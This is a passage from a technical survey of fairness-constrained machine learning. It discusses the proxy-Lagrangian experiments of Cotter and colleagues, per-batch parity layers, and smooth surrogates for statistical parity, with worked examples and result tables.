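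*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) does allow kinks. The method passes each estimated violation through a curved function that rises steeply for violated constraints. The curvature introduces a bias of at most the variance of the batch estimate divided by $2p$, where $p$ is a penalty parameter. For the estimate with a standard error of 0.118, this bound is 0.007 at $p = 1$ and 0.07 at $p = 0.1$. The bias always makes the constraint stricter, so a model that satisfies the biased constraint also satisfies the original. But a bias of 0.07 could rule out most of the models that meet a slack of 0.02.

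The convergence theorem shows that training approaches a stationary point of the distorted Lagrangian, but does not guarantee feasibility. The proof relies on shrinking the multiplier updates so quickly that the multipliers settle, which can happen before the constraints hold.

Bosák and colleagues also describe a problem on which their method, SSL-ALM and the switching subgradient method fail. The model is a single ReLU unit with two parameters, $w$ and $b$, under a fairness constraint. If training starts where $w + b$ is negative, the unit outputs zero and the gradients of the loss and the constraint are both zero. No multiplier, however large, can then move the model, and the starting point can be arbitrarily far from the feasible region. The gradients are zero in every batch, so mini-batch noise plays no part in this failure. It depends on a bad starting point, so it doesn't show that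 such methods usually fail, but any general guarantee will need an assumption that excludes it. Bosák and colleagues leave open which assumption would do this and still hold for realistic networks.

None of these theorems covers positive-prediction rates, because the rates jump when decisions flip. For statistical parity, the guarantees would apply only to a smooth substitute for the rate.

### Parity in every batch

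*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) builds the constraint into the network as a final layer. This layer takes the raw scores of a whole batch and returns the closest set of scores whose group averages differ by at most a tolerance. Training passes gradients through the layer, so the rest of the network adapts to the correction.

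Suppose a batch has 10 minority members with an average score of 0.40 and 90 others with an average of 0.50, and the tolerance is 0.02. If the layer minimises squared distance from the original scores, it raises every minority score by 0.072 and lowers every other score by 0.008, so the averages become 0.472 and 0.492. The minority scores move nine times as far because changing ten scores adds less squared distance than changing ninety by the same amount. The layer needs each applicant's group as an input at decision time, and an applicant's corrected score depends on who else is in the batch.

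Parity in each batch does not always add up to parity overall. Imagine two batches of 100 applicants from different branches of the bank.

| Branch | Group A | Group B | Average score, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Second | 10 | 90 | 0.2 |

The gap is zero within each branch. Across both branches, group A averages 0.56 and group B 0.24, a gap of 0.32, because most of group A applied at the branch with high scores.

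Troxell and colleagues prove that the overall gap is at most

$$\epsilon + \Delta_p\, R\left(\frac{1}{\bar p} + \frac{1}{1-\bar p}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance in each batch, $\bar p$ is one group's overall share, $\Delta_p$ is the largest deviation of that share in any batch, and $R$ is the largest absolute group average. If every batch has the same group proportions, $\Delta_p$ is zero and parity per batch implies parity overall. A developer can arrange this with stratified sampling, which fixes the number drawn from each group. For random batches the bound is weak. With a 10% minority, a share that strays by 8 points in the worst batch and an $R$ of 0.5, it allows an overall gap of 0.44 on top of the tolerance.

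The layer also shifts people's scores to remove random gaps, which appear in small batches even when the model has perfect parity. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that constraints on small batches can be too restrictive. For batches below a chosen size, 256 or 2,000 in their experiments, they replace the hard limit with a penalty on the gap. The penalty's weight works like a multiplier and carries over from one batch to the next. It rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise, in steps that shrink over time.

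The method provably brings the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, to or below the tolerance after enough batches. This average uses absolute gaps, so the bias described earlier applies here too. When group proportions are constant, a low average guarantees a low overall gap. The reverse is false, so the method may keep adjusting scores that already satisfy parity overall.

The layer equalises average scores, but the groups' approval rates can still differ. If half of group A scores 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.5, both averages are 0.5. If the bank approves scores of 0.5 or higher, it approves half of group A and all of group B.

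## The original experiments by Cotter and colleagues

None of the theorems so far covers the case most developers care about, a neural network trained by mini-batch gradient descent under a constraint on counted decisions. Whether the proxy-Lagrangian method works there has to be tested by experiment. Cotter and colleagues published the main set of experiments in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2019, and the figures below come from their September 2018 manuscript. Only one of the seven experiments tested statistical parity, and it used a linear model. The neural networks were trained under other rate constraints, so their results are only indirect evidence about parity.

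### Seven data sets

| Data set | Training examples | Model | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 31,647 | Linear | Statistical parity for 5 age groups |
| Adult | 34,189 | Linear | Equal opportunity for 4 groups |
| COMPAS | 4,320 | Network, 10 hidden units | Equal opportunity for 4 groups |
| Business Entity Resolution | 11,560 | Network, 16 hidden units | 18 on minimum recall, 1 on equal accuracy |
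| Thresholding | 70,874 | Network, 32 hidden units | Minimum accuracy on expert-labelled examples |
| Map Intent | 420,000 | Lattice ensemble | Accuracy no worse than the old model's in 10 regions |
| Filtering | 1,282,532 | Lattice ensemble | 11 limits on losing the old model's correct decisions |

The first three are public benchmarks, and the other four are classification problems from Google. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive. A lattice is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries, and the ensembles combine 50 or 300 small lattices. In every experiment except Thresholding, the model's inputs included the groups that the constraints referred to.

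### Twelve methods and a rule for choosing settings

Cotter and colleagues handled the constraints in three ways. In the first, both players used the hinge, so the multipliers responded to it instead of the real rates. In the second, the proxy-Lagrangian method proper, the multiplier player used the true constraints and the matrix update that controls swap regret. The third was a simpler variant that kept the true constraints but used ordinary multipliers, aiming only at low external regret.

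For each of these, they tried four ways of obtaining a final model:

- a random draw from all the saved models, with equal probabilities
- the small mixture of at most $m+1$ models that the linear programme selects
- the last iterate
- the best iterate, according to a ranking on the training data

Cotter and colleagues compared these twelve methods with an unconstrained model. Their random draw gave every model the same probability, whereas the one in Theorem 2 favours models from rounds with a high weight on the training loss. Early models that had barely been trained therefore counted as much as later ones.

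Constrained training produces two results to judge, error and violation, and the learning rate that is best for one is often not best for the other. Cotter and colleagues considered several rules for choosing between settings, found none perfect and settled on one that uses ranks. They rank all the settings by validation loss and again by worst validation violation. Each setting's score is the poorer of its two ranks, and the lowest score wins, with ties going to the lower loss. Here is an invented example:

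| Setting | Validation loss | Worst violation | Ranks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.030 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| B | 0.092 | 0.004 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.110 | −0.020 | 3 and 1 | 3 |

The rule selects setting B, although B violates the constraint and C does not. No other setting is better than the selected one on both measures, but the rule gives no extra weight to satisfying a constraint, and ranks do not reflect the size of the differences. Cotter and colleagues used the same rule to pick the best iterate.

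The comparison with the unconstrained model slightly favours the constrained methods. Cotter and colleagues tuned one learning rate for the unconstrained model and two for each constrained method, in powers of ten around 0.001, so the constrained methods had more chances to find a good run. The results also come from a single random split of each data set and have no error bars.

### The one test of statistical parity

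The Bank Marketing data record whether customers signed up for a product that a bank was promoting. Cotter and colleagues divided the customers into five age groups at the quintiles of the training set and gave each group a parity constraint with an additive slack of 2%. Their printed formula is

$$p^+(D_k) \le p^+(D) - .02\%$$

The printed constraint must be a misprint, because no classifier can satisfy it. The overall rate is a weighted average of the five groups' rates, so the groups cannot all be below it. The slack was 0.02, since a model that labels nobody positive has a parity gap of zero and its reported violation is exactly −0.02. The direction of the constraint is less clear. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a ceiling two percentage points above the overall rate, while reversing the inequality gives a floor two points below it. Either version limits the groups' rates on only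 one side, so with five groups of equal size, four could be at the limit while the fifth was eight points from the overall rate on the other side.

| Method | Test error | Test violation | Worst group's gap to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.0937 | 0.0152 | 3.5 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, small mixture | 0.0951 | 0.0019 | 2.2 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, best iterate | 0.0932 | −0.0041 | 1.6 points |
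| Hinge for both players, small mixture | 0.0949 | −0.0030 | 1.7 points |
| Hinge for both players, last iterate | 0.1140 | −0.0200 | 0 points |

Compared with the unconstrained model, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture reduced the gap by more than a third and made about 13 more errors among 9,042 test customers. The best iterate reduced the gap by more than half and made about five fewer errors. The parity constraint therefore barely affected accuracy here, but the unconstrained model was already within 1.5 points of the limit, so it needed little correction.

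The figures are too close to rank the methods. Each age group has about 1,800 test customers. If the model labels 5% of them positive, the standard error of one group's gap is about half a percentage point, which is close to the difference between the proxy-Lagrangian mixture and its best iterate. The hinge mixture did slightly better than the proxy-Lagrangian mixture on both measures, but chance could explain those margins too.

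The last row is a degenerate solution in which the model always predicts the more common class, that the customer will not sign up. It satisfies parity perfectly because every group's positive-prediction rate is zero, and its error of 11.4% is the share of test customers who did sign up. A likely cause is the conflict between hinge constraints described earlier, which keeps the multipliers rising after parity holds. The rising multipliers push all the scores towards one value, which is negative because few customers sign up. The last iterate of the proxy-Lagrangian run, whose multipliers depended on the real rates, had an error of 9.54%.

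This experiment avoids most of the difficulties that motivated the method. The model is linear, so training has an equilibrium, whereas neural networks can lack one and cycle as a result. The model also received each customer's age group as an input, so it could satisfy parity by adding a constant to one group's scores. A developer could get the same effect by adjusting that group's decision threshold after training. Cotter and colleagues did not compare against threshold adjustment, so the experiment does not show whether constrained training did any better.

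### Oscillation on COMPAS

The COMPAS data, which ProPublica compiled, record whether defendants reoffended, and the network predicts who will. Because a positive prediction harms the defendant, the constraint limits how often the model can make one. Among people who reoffended, the share the model labels positive may be at most five percentage points higher in any group than overall. The four groups are Black, White, male and female defendants.

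On the test set, the unconstrained network exceeded the ceiling by 10.8 points and had an error of 31.1%. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture cut the violation to 1.1 points with an error of 31.7%. The best iterate of the external-regret variant was 0.85 points below the ceiling, and its error of 31.0% was no higher than the unconstrained network's. The hinge mixture had a much higher error of 36.8% and still exceeded the ceiling by 2.8 points.

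These results are encouraging for a non-convex model, but the data set is small, and its validation set held only 612 people. The external-regret iterate that did so well on the test set had a violation of 8.0 points on the validation set, and the unconstrained network had a violation of 21.4 points there, twice its test figure. Every method looked worse on the validation set, which was used to choose the hyperparameters, than on the test set.

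Cotter and colleagues also plotted the error and the violations of every iterate during training, and both oscillated. They suggest that the game may have no pure equilibrium for training to converge to. The plot is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it. Iterates can also circle an equilibrium that exists, as they do in some convex problems, and noisy batches or large step sizes can cause similar oscillation.

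Whatever the cause, oscillation makes the last iterate unreliable. With the hinge for both players, the last iterate violated the constraint by 12.8 points on the training data, more than the 11.5 points for the network trained without the constraint.

### Why the method failed on Adult

The Adult data come from a census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraints required each group's positive-prediction rate among its high earners to be at least 95% of the rate among all high earners. The groups were again Black, White, female and male.

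| Proxy-Lagrangian mixture | Worst violation |
|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0176 |
| Validation set | 0.0023 |
| Test set | 0.0559 |

The unconstrained model's test violation was 0.0555, so the constraint did not reduce the violation on new data. The test error did not improve either. Cotter and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Black high earners, whose predictions determine whether that group's constraint holds. The training set contained 345 of them, the validation set 42 and the test set 179.

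The group has only 42 people in the validation set, so changing one prediction moves its rate by 2.4 percentage points. The standard error of a rate near one half is 7.7 points on the validation set, 3.7 on the test set and 2.7 on the training set. A validation violation of 0.0023 is therefore very weak evidence of the true violation, yet it helped to decide which run won. Black high earners also make up only about 1% of the training examples, so the mini-batch noise described earlier affects training.

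Other methods did better on the same data. The best iterate of the external-regret variant had the same test error as the proxy-Lagrangian mixture, 0.1432, and narrowly satisfied the constraints, with a violation of −0.0015. A violation this close to zero, measured on 179 people, could easily become positive on another sample.

In *Two-Player Games*, Cotter and colleagues tested nearly the same problem on the Adult dataset, with a linear model and four 95% constraints, and the method worked. They saved 100 models during 5,000 training steps. The table gives the test results, with each group's rate as a percentage of the rate for all high earners.

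| Method | Test error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both players, small mixture | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, small mixture | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The proxy-Lagrangian mixture contained three models and matched the unconstrained error, but it narrowly missed the 95% target for both groups. The hinge version overshot the target, and the extra margin lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. The margin also made up for the difference between training and test data, so the hinge version satisfied every constraint on the test set. The two Adult experiments used different splits, optimisers and tuning grids. When such changes can turn a success into a failure, one run is weak evidence about the method.

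### Training and test violations on Google's data

In Business Entity Resolution, a network predicts whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The constraints required recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries, for chains, and for non-chain businesses. Another constraint required accuracy on non-chain businesses to be within ten points of the accuracy on chains.

| Method | Training violation | Test violation | Test error |
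|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.1727 | 0.2357 | 0.1520 |
| Hinge for both players, small mixture | 0 | 0.0282 | 0.2535 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, small mixture | 0 | 0.0898 | 0.1983 |
| External regret, best iterate | 0.0026 | 0.0750 | 0.2049 |

The proxy-Lagrangian mixture satisfied every constraint on the training data but violated one by nine points on the test data. Some countries contributed very few examples. The reported figure is also the largest of 19 noisy violations, so it is biased upwards. The hinge mixture again generalised better because it satisfied the training constraints by a wider margin, but this again made it less accurate, with a test error 5.5 points higher.

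The gap was much smaller with more data. In Filtering, a model decides which search results are too irrelevant to show, and it may reverse at most 5% of the old model's correct decisions in any region. The old model's test error was 39.7%. Unconstrained training reduced it to 27.6% but reversed 37% of the old model's correct decisions in the worst region. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture satisfied the limit on the training data, exceeded it by 1.3 points on the test data and had an error of 32.4%. The constraint thus reduced the improvement in accuracy by about 40% but led to far fewer reversals.

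The proxy-Lagrangian method succeeded most clearly on Map Intent, where the model predicts whether a search query calls for a map and must be at least as accurate as the old model in each of ten regions. The mixture and the best iterate were the same model, with a test error of 30.0% and a violation of 1.8 points. The hinge and external-regret variants did little better than the unconstrained model, which had an error of 31.0% and a violation of 3.2 points. But this constraint is on accuracy, so reducing the training loss also tends to help satisfy it, unlike a parity constraint on groups with different base rates. The training error was also lower with the constraints (29.5%) than without them (30.9%). Constraints can only narrow the choice of models, so part of this gain probably came from the additional tuning or a lucky run. Map Intent also showed that rate constraints can be combined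 with other kinds, since the same model had to satisfy 148,800 constraints requiring its output to be monotonic in certain inputs.

In Thresholding, a network determines how many businesses from a ranked list to show. Its 70,874 training labels are noisy, so Cotter and colleagues added 1,814 "steering examples", carefully labelled by experts, and required 67% accuracy on them. Training on the noisy data alone missed this target by 3.2 points, and training on the steering examples alone raised the error on the noisy test data from 35.4% to 39.3%. The twelve constrained methods had test errors between 35.1% and 35.9%. Ten of them met the target and the other two missed it by 0.1 points. The paper reports only one violation figure for the steering set, so it doesn't show whether the constraint holds on new expert-labelled cases.

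### A larger network without proxies

The other experiment in *Two-Player Games* used a network with 1,024 hidden units, far wider than the networks above. The task was to recognise handwritten digits that Chen and colleagues had corrupted in four different ways, and the goal was to minimise the worst of the four losses. Cotter and colleagues rewrote this as a constrained problem and trained with the ordinary Lagrangian for 50,000 steps.

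The linear programme chose a single model from the 100 saved. Its test errors on the four sets were between 1.62% and 1.67%, compared with 1.75% to 1.92% for the last iterate of ordinary training on the combined data. This supports the selection step, but the losses were smooth, so the experiment needed no proxies, and it did not involve positive-prediction rates. Statistical parity appears in *Two-Player Games* only as a motivating example, in the form of the 80% rule.

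### How the methods compare

Cotter and colleagues recommend two methods, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture and the best iterate of the external-regret variant. The table compares them with the hinge mixture. Each cell gives the test error followed by the violation, which is also measured on the test set except for Thresholding.

| Data set | Hinge mixture | Proxy-Lagrangian mixture | External regret, best iterate |
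|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.095, −0.003 | 0.095, 0.002 | 0.095, −0.006 |
| Adult | 0.144, 0.003 | 0.143, 0.056 | 0.143, −0.002 |
| COMPAS | 0.368, 0.028 | 0.317, 0.011 | 0.310, −0.009 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.254, 0.028 | 0.198, 0.090 | 0.205, 0.075 |
| Thresholding | 0.358, 0.000 | 0.356, −0.003 | 0.352, −0.001 |
| Map Intent | 0.312, 0.031 | 0.300, 0.018 | 0.310, 0.023 |
| Filtering | 0.337, −0.001 | 0.324, 0.013 | 0.319, 0.014 |

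Their clearest finding is that giving the multiplier player the true constraints generally helps, and the results on the training data support it best. The external-regret mixture had a lower training error than the hinge mixture on six of the seven data sets, with an equal or lower constraint violation. Cotter and colleagues count all seven, but on Thresholding the external-regret mixture had the higher training error, 0.3605 against 0.3601.

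The test results are less clear. On COMPAS, Thresholding and Map Intent, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture was more accurate than the hinge mixture and violated the constraints less. It was very slightly worse on both measures on Bank Marketing, the only parity problem. On the other three problems it was more accurate but violated the constraints more. Cotter and colleagues say their results are inconclusive on whether the method gives better solutions in practice.

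On all six data sets where the violation was reported separately for test data, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture broke at least one constraint. This is partly because the linear programme finds the lowest-error mixture that satisfies the constraints on the training data. That mixture is usually exactly at the limit, so even a slight unfavourable difference in new data causes a violation. A method that stops short of the limit has some protection against this.

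The experiments also did not show that controlling swap regret is worth the extra effort. The proxy-Lagrangian method usually had slightly lower test error than the external-regret variant but slightly higher constraint violations, and it was clearly better on both only for Map Intent. These results don't contradict the theory, because the two-group counterexample given earlier requires training to alternate between models in a particular way, which may rarely happen.

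Randomised classifiers were less necessary than the theory suggests. For the proxy-Lagrangian method, the best iterate was never worse than the small mixture on both test measures at once. The last iterate was less reliable, and Cotter and colleagues found it strictly worse than the best one on the test data for four of the seven problems. However, all the neural networks in these comparisons were tiny by current standards, and the best iterate has no theoretical guarantee.

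### Advice to developers

Cotter and colleagues present the external-regret variant with the best iterate as the easier of their two recommendations. However, the developer has to store every iterate that no other iterate beats on both error and violation, which in the worst case is all of them. They caution against using the hinge for both players, because it saves hardly any work and generally gave worse test results.

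They also advise developers to expect constraints to hold less well on new data than in training, and to set a tighter limit to allow for this, especially for small groups. In the Bank Marketing problem, a developer who needs a gap of at most two points might train with a slack of one point. How much to tighten depends on group size, and the experiments did not test any particular amount.

If some groups are much harder to classify than others, forcing their results to be equal may leave only degenerate classifiers, so Cotter and colleagues prefer to set a minimum accuracy for each group. They define a similar alternative to statistical parity, minimum coverage, which sets a fixed floor for every group's positive-prediction rate and, like parity, needs no labels. A floor of 5% would have ruled out the Bank Marketing model that predicted no sign-ups, but it would also have allowed one age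 group to have a much higher rate than the rest.

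## Experiments on smooth substitutes for the positive-prediction rate

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and its model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.51 and everyone in group B a score of 0.49. The average scores differ by 0.02, so the model satisfies a constraint on average scores with a slack of 0.02. Yet the bank approves all of group A and nobody in group B, which is the largest possible parity gap. If every score drops by 0.02, the averages still differ by 0.02, but the bank refuses everyone and the gap is zero.

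Any smooth surrogate for the rate can cause such errors, and their size depends on the surrogate and on how flexible the model is.

### The main surrogates

The oldest common choice is the covariance between group membership and score, which Zafar and colleagues introduced as a training constraint in 2017. With $z_i = 1$ for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and scores measured from the threshold, it is

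$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)\,f(x_i) = q(1-q)\,(\bar f_A - \bar f_B)$$

where $q$ is group A's share of the population and $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the average scores. Limiting the covariance therefore limits the gap in average scores. The constraint is convex for a linear model, which made it popular. But scores have no upper limit. If one approved applicant among the 400 in group B goes from a score of 1 to a score of 1,001, the group's average rises by 2.5 and no decision changes.

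Averaging predicted probabilities avoids this, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Padala and Gujar do this in *FNNC*. The average is still a surrogate, although they present it as a way to train without defining one. Their network turns two outputs into a probability, which equals the sigmoid $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ of the difference between the outputs. The opening example satisfies a constraint on these averages at a tolerance of 0.02. Such a constraint can also conflict with calibration, the property that 80% of the cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. Padala and Gujar want classifiers to be calibrated, but a model that is calibrated within each group has average probabilities equal to the groups' base rates. If those differ, equal averages require wrong probabilities for at least one group.

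The log-sigmoid surrogate, $-\log\sigma(-f) = \log(1+e^f)$, is smooth and similar in shape to the hinge. Divided by $\log 2$, it is never smaller than the 0–1 indicator of a positive prediction. The table compares each surrogate's value for four applicants.

| Surrogate | Score −2 | Score −0.1 | Score 0.1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear (covariance) | −2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
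| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid of 50 times the score | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid divided by log 2 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 3.07 |

### Satisfied constraints and remaining gaps

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, measured both the true gap and the surrogate gap. They trained classifiers ten times on each of six data sets, with every method set to aim for exact parity. The models could not use the protected attribute as an input. Some were linear, and others used an RBF kernel, which scores a case by its similarity to up to 1,000 training cases and allows much more complicated decision boundaries.

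They also ran the method of Cotter and colleagues, using Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library. The table shows average test results for three data sets: CelebA (whether a celebrity is smiling, with parity by sex), Adult (income, by sex) and Communities and Crime (whether a community has a high rate of violent crime, by racial composition).

| Data set and model | Constraint | True parity gap | Gap in average scores | Error |
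|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | None | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, linear | Covariance | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, linear | Cotter and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Adult, RBF | None | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Adult, RBF | Covariance | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Adult, RBF | Cotter and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Communities, RBF | None | 0.67 | 2.64 | 0.14 |
| Communities, RBF | Covariance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
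| Communities, RBF | Cotter and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

On Adult, the covariance constraint almost removed the gap in average scores but left the parity gap unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can change its scores for a few selected people, which shifts the average score a lot but barely changes the positive-prediction rate. In a separate test on 1,000 Adult cases, tightening the covariance limit affected the true parity gap only when they also limited the model's complexity with strong regularisation.

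The constraint also failed on CelebA with a linear model, so model flexibility does not fully explain the failure. Adding a constant to every score can change who is above the threshold but leaves the covariance the same, as in the opening example.

The comparison depends on how the methods are tuned. Lohaus and colleagues chose each method's settings for accuracy. When they instead chose the settings with the smallest gap among reasonably accurate ones, the covariance methods became about as fair as the others on most data sets, though still not on CelebA with a linear model. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness.

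Their own method, SearchFair, trains a classifier with a hinge penalty of fixed weight, measures the true gap, and adjusts the weight by binary search. If the training problem is strongly convex and some technical conditions hold, the true gap changes continuously with the weight. So if one weight favours group A and another favours group B, some weight between them gives exact parity. This argument does not extend to neural networks. SearchFair's average gaps were 0.07 or less throughout the experiments.

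Recent papers still use averages and convex surrogates. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises gaps in mean scores, but warns that a smaller penalty need not mean a smaller gap in decisions. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) tests an optimiser on COMPAS with a rescaled log-sigmoid in place of each rate. The optimiser converges quickly on that problem, but this does not show whether the classifier's decisions satisfy parity. Troxell and colleagues considered constraining the counts of positive predictions in their fairness layer, but rejected this as computationally impractical.

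### Training that runs away

Training with an unbounded surrogate can also make the model useless. *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) proves this for the Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier.

Suppose 6% of group A and 2% of group B have a yes-or-no feature, group A has the higher approval rate, and 1% of all applicants have both the feature and a positive label. Lowering the feature's weight by 1 reduces the gap in average scores by 0.04. It raises the training loss by at most 0.01, because the loss increases only for applicants with both the feature and a positive label. With a multiplier of 0.3 on the linear surrogate, each such step lowers the penalty by 0.012, which is more than the loss can rise, so the Lagrangian falls without limit as the weight goes to minus infinity. Once the model rejects everyone with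 the feature, lowering the weight further changes no decisions.

The critical multiplier in this example is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. Every feature that differs between the groups has its own critical value, and the lowest one is the limit for the whole model. On Adult, Bendekgey and Sudderth found a limit of about 0.066, set by the feature for working in protective services. Exceeding this limit barely lowers accuracy, because only 4% of the people have that job, but it noticeably raises the loss.

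A single outlier can greatly reduce the accuracy that a linear surrogate achieves at a given parity gap. In one experiment on artificial data, a linear surrogate reduced the gap to 0.03 with an accuracy of 74%. Adding one distant point, which an unconstrained classifier already labelled correctly, lowered the accuracy at the same gap to 53%.

Deep networks make the problem worse because they learn their own features. A network can construct a feature with a very low critical multiplier, which reduces the surrogate gap but does little to improve parity. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a large image network from scratch on CelebA, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately, with a mean log-likelihood 1,000 times worse than that of the alternatives. It failed less badly on two tasks where they started from pre-trained networks. They conjecture that pre-training protects against this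 kind of collapse, but they did not isolate its effect.

### Surrogates for image and text models

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements.

The **log-sigmoid difference** has the same form as the cross-entropy loss, so the two combine into a single loss that weights people differently. With a multiplier of 0.1 in the loan example, where group A is 60% of applicants, the weights are as follows.

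| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Group B | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Training then gives more weight to group B's good borrowers and group A's bad ones. If the multiplier is at most 0.4, the smaller group's share, no weight is negative and the loss cannot decrease without limit. However, parity is not guaranteed, and the method now depends on the labels even though parity does not.

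**Log-sigmoid sum.** This version replaces group A's approvals and group B's refusals with log-sigmoids, where the hinge proxy uses hinges. The sum is an upper bound on the parity gap and has a fixed lower bound, so the training loss cannot decrease without limit at any multiplier. It also penalises confident scores in both directions.

**Sigmoid.** A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, which also prevents runaway training. But it is not convex, and its gradient is almost zero for extreme scores.

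Bendekgey and Sudderth tested these surrogates on CelebA, on another set of face photographs, and on Yelp reviews, where BERT predicted whether a reviewer gave at least four stars and the groups came from reviewers' first names. They trained each surrogate with many penalty weights and compared the accuracy and parity gap on test data. The log-sigmoid difference performed very well despite having the weakest guarantee. The log-sigmoid sum gave poorer likelihoods, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the larger tasks, which they attributed to additional local optima. SearchFair, which is restricted to kernel models, lost a lot of accuracy on the face photographs.

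These experiments used only two groups. They also used a single penalty weight, chosen by trial and error, so they did not test the surrogates with multipliers that change during training.

### Sharp and soft surrogates

The sigmoid can be made adjustable by writing it as $\sigma(wf)$, where a larger $w$ makes it steeper at the threshold and closer to the true count. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) bound the difference between the true gap and its surrogate, which they call the surrogate-fairness gap.

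If each person's surrogate value is within $\gamma$ of the 0 or 1 it approximates, each group's average surrogate value is within $\gamma$ of its true positive-prediction rate. A surrogate gap of at most $\epsilon$ then guarantees a true gap of at most $\epsilon + 2\gamma$. Yao and colleagues give a tighter bound, $\epsilon/2 + \gamma$, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give $\epsilon + \gamma$. Both must be mistaken, because in the opening example, where $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\gamma$ is 0.49, they give 0.50 and 0.51, but the true gap is 1. The corrected bound, $\epsilon + 2\gamma$, gives exactly 1.

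With $w = 50$, any applicant scoring at least 0.1 from the threshold has an error below 0.007. Closer applicants have an error of at most 0.5 each, so 20 of them in a group of 400 shift the group's rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead bounds the smoothing error using the density of scores near the threshold. The main term is $4L\log 2/w$, where $L$ is the highest density. For $L = 0.2$, this term is 0.011 at $w = 50$, which is small enough for a slack of 0.02, but 0.55 at $w = 1$, which is too large to be useful.

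The price of a sharp surrogate is its gradient.

| Distance of score from threshold | Slope of $\sigma(f)$ | Slope of $\sigma(50f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | less than 0.000000001 |

Only people very close to the threshold influence a sharp surrogate's gradient. If 5% of a minority scores within 0.1 of the threshold, about half of all batches with 13 minority members contain no such person. The constraint's effect on the model can therefore swing from almost nothing in one batch to very large in the next. A soft sigmoid gives a steady gradient because nearly everyone contributes to it, but it is the gradient of the average predicted probability rather than of the positive-prediction rate.

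Yao and colleagues recommend a moderate $w$, since a few people near the threshold do little harm to the bound. They trained linear classifiers with a fairness penalty on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. Their adjustable sigmoid gave smaller true gaps than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates, and its results varied less between runs. They attribute the problems with unbounded surrogates to people who score far from the threshold. These people made up over 5% of the test cases on Adult and COMPAS, and almost all of them were predicted positive. Choosing $w$ automatically remains an open problem.

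Khatti and colleagues did not see this drawback. They trained with hard constraints requiring one group's rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's. They used a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on law school data. At each step, their algorithm solves a small quadratic problem that includes a linear approximation of the constraints. With an unscaled sigmoid, the true ratio fell far short of the target. After they multiplied the scores by 50, it closely matched the target with both the sigmoid and their own smoothed step function.

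The unscaled sigmoid failed partly because of its inputs. The models already output probabilities, and the sigmoid is applied to the probability minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it can only take values from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio between any two groups' averages is then at least about 0.61, so any target below that is always met, whatever the decisions are.

Their success with sharp surrogates comes mainly from runs that used the whole training set at every step (26,048 people on Adult), so some were always near the threshold. Mini-batch runs in the appendix also met the constraints. Training was slow, with an average Adult run on a laptop taking 149 minutes with the covariance, 217 with the sigmoid and 380 with the smoothed step. At a target ratio of 0.8, accuracy on Adult was 81.4%, against 75.6% for a model that predicts a low income for everyone. On the law school data it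 was 90.1%, but predicting the more common label for everyone gives 89.1%, so that test could hardly reveal a loss of accuracy.

A surrogate can be judged by the decisions it leads to as well as by its closeness to the true count. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives conditions under which, for a fixed trade-off between error and parity, the model that minimises the smooth objective makes the same decisions as the one that minimises the true objective. A surrogate can meet these conditions even if it is far from the true count for individual scores. But the result concerns exact minimisers over the whole population, which gradient descent on a network may never reach.

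### How much the true constraint corrects

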